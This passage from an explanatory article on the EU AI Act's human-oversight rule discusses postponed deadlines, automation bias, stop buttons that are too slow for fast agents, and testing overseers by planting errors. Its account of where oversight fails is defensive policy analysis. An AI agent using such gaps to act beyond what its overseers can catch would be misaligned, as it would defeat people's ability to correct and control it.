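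This was due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

The article covers most of the conditions that an overseer needs to catch an error. Its treatment of automation bias looks weaker, since the 2010 review of experiments concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. A stop button is also of little use against an agent that finishes in nine seconds, so a developer that takes the word "effectively" seriously would have to slow the agent down or limit what it can do. Many agents also fall outside the rule, since a general coding assistant or web-browsing agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database or send a message to the police.

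The law does not set a minimum catch rate, so a company could provide a trained overseer, a clear display and a stop button without knowing whether the overseer catches 90% of the errors or 10%. The company could measure this by planting errors among an agent's requests, provided the test resembles the real work, including where the overseers believe the requests come from. Goulas and colleagues (2026) found that experts corrected identical advice differently when they were told that it came from AI. A company that tests its overseers with errors labelled as a colleague's work may therefore misjudge how well they check an agent.
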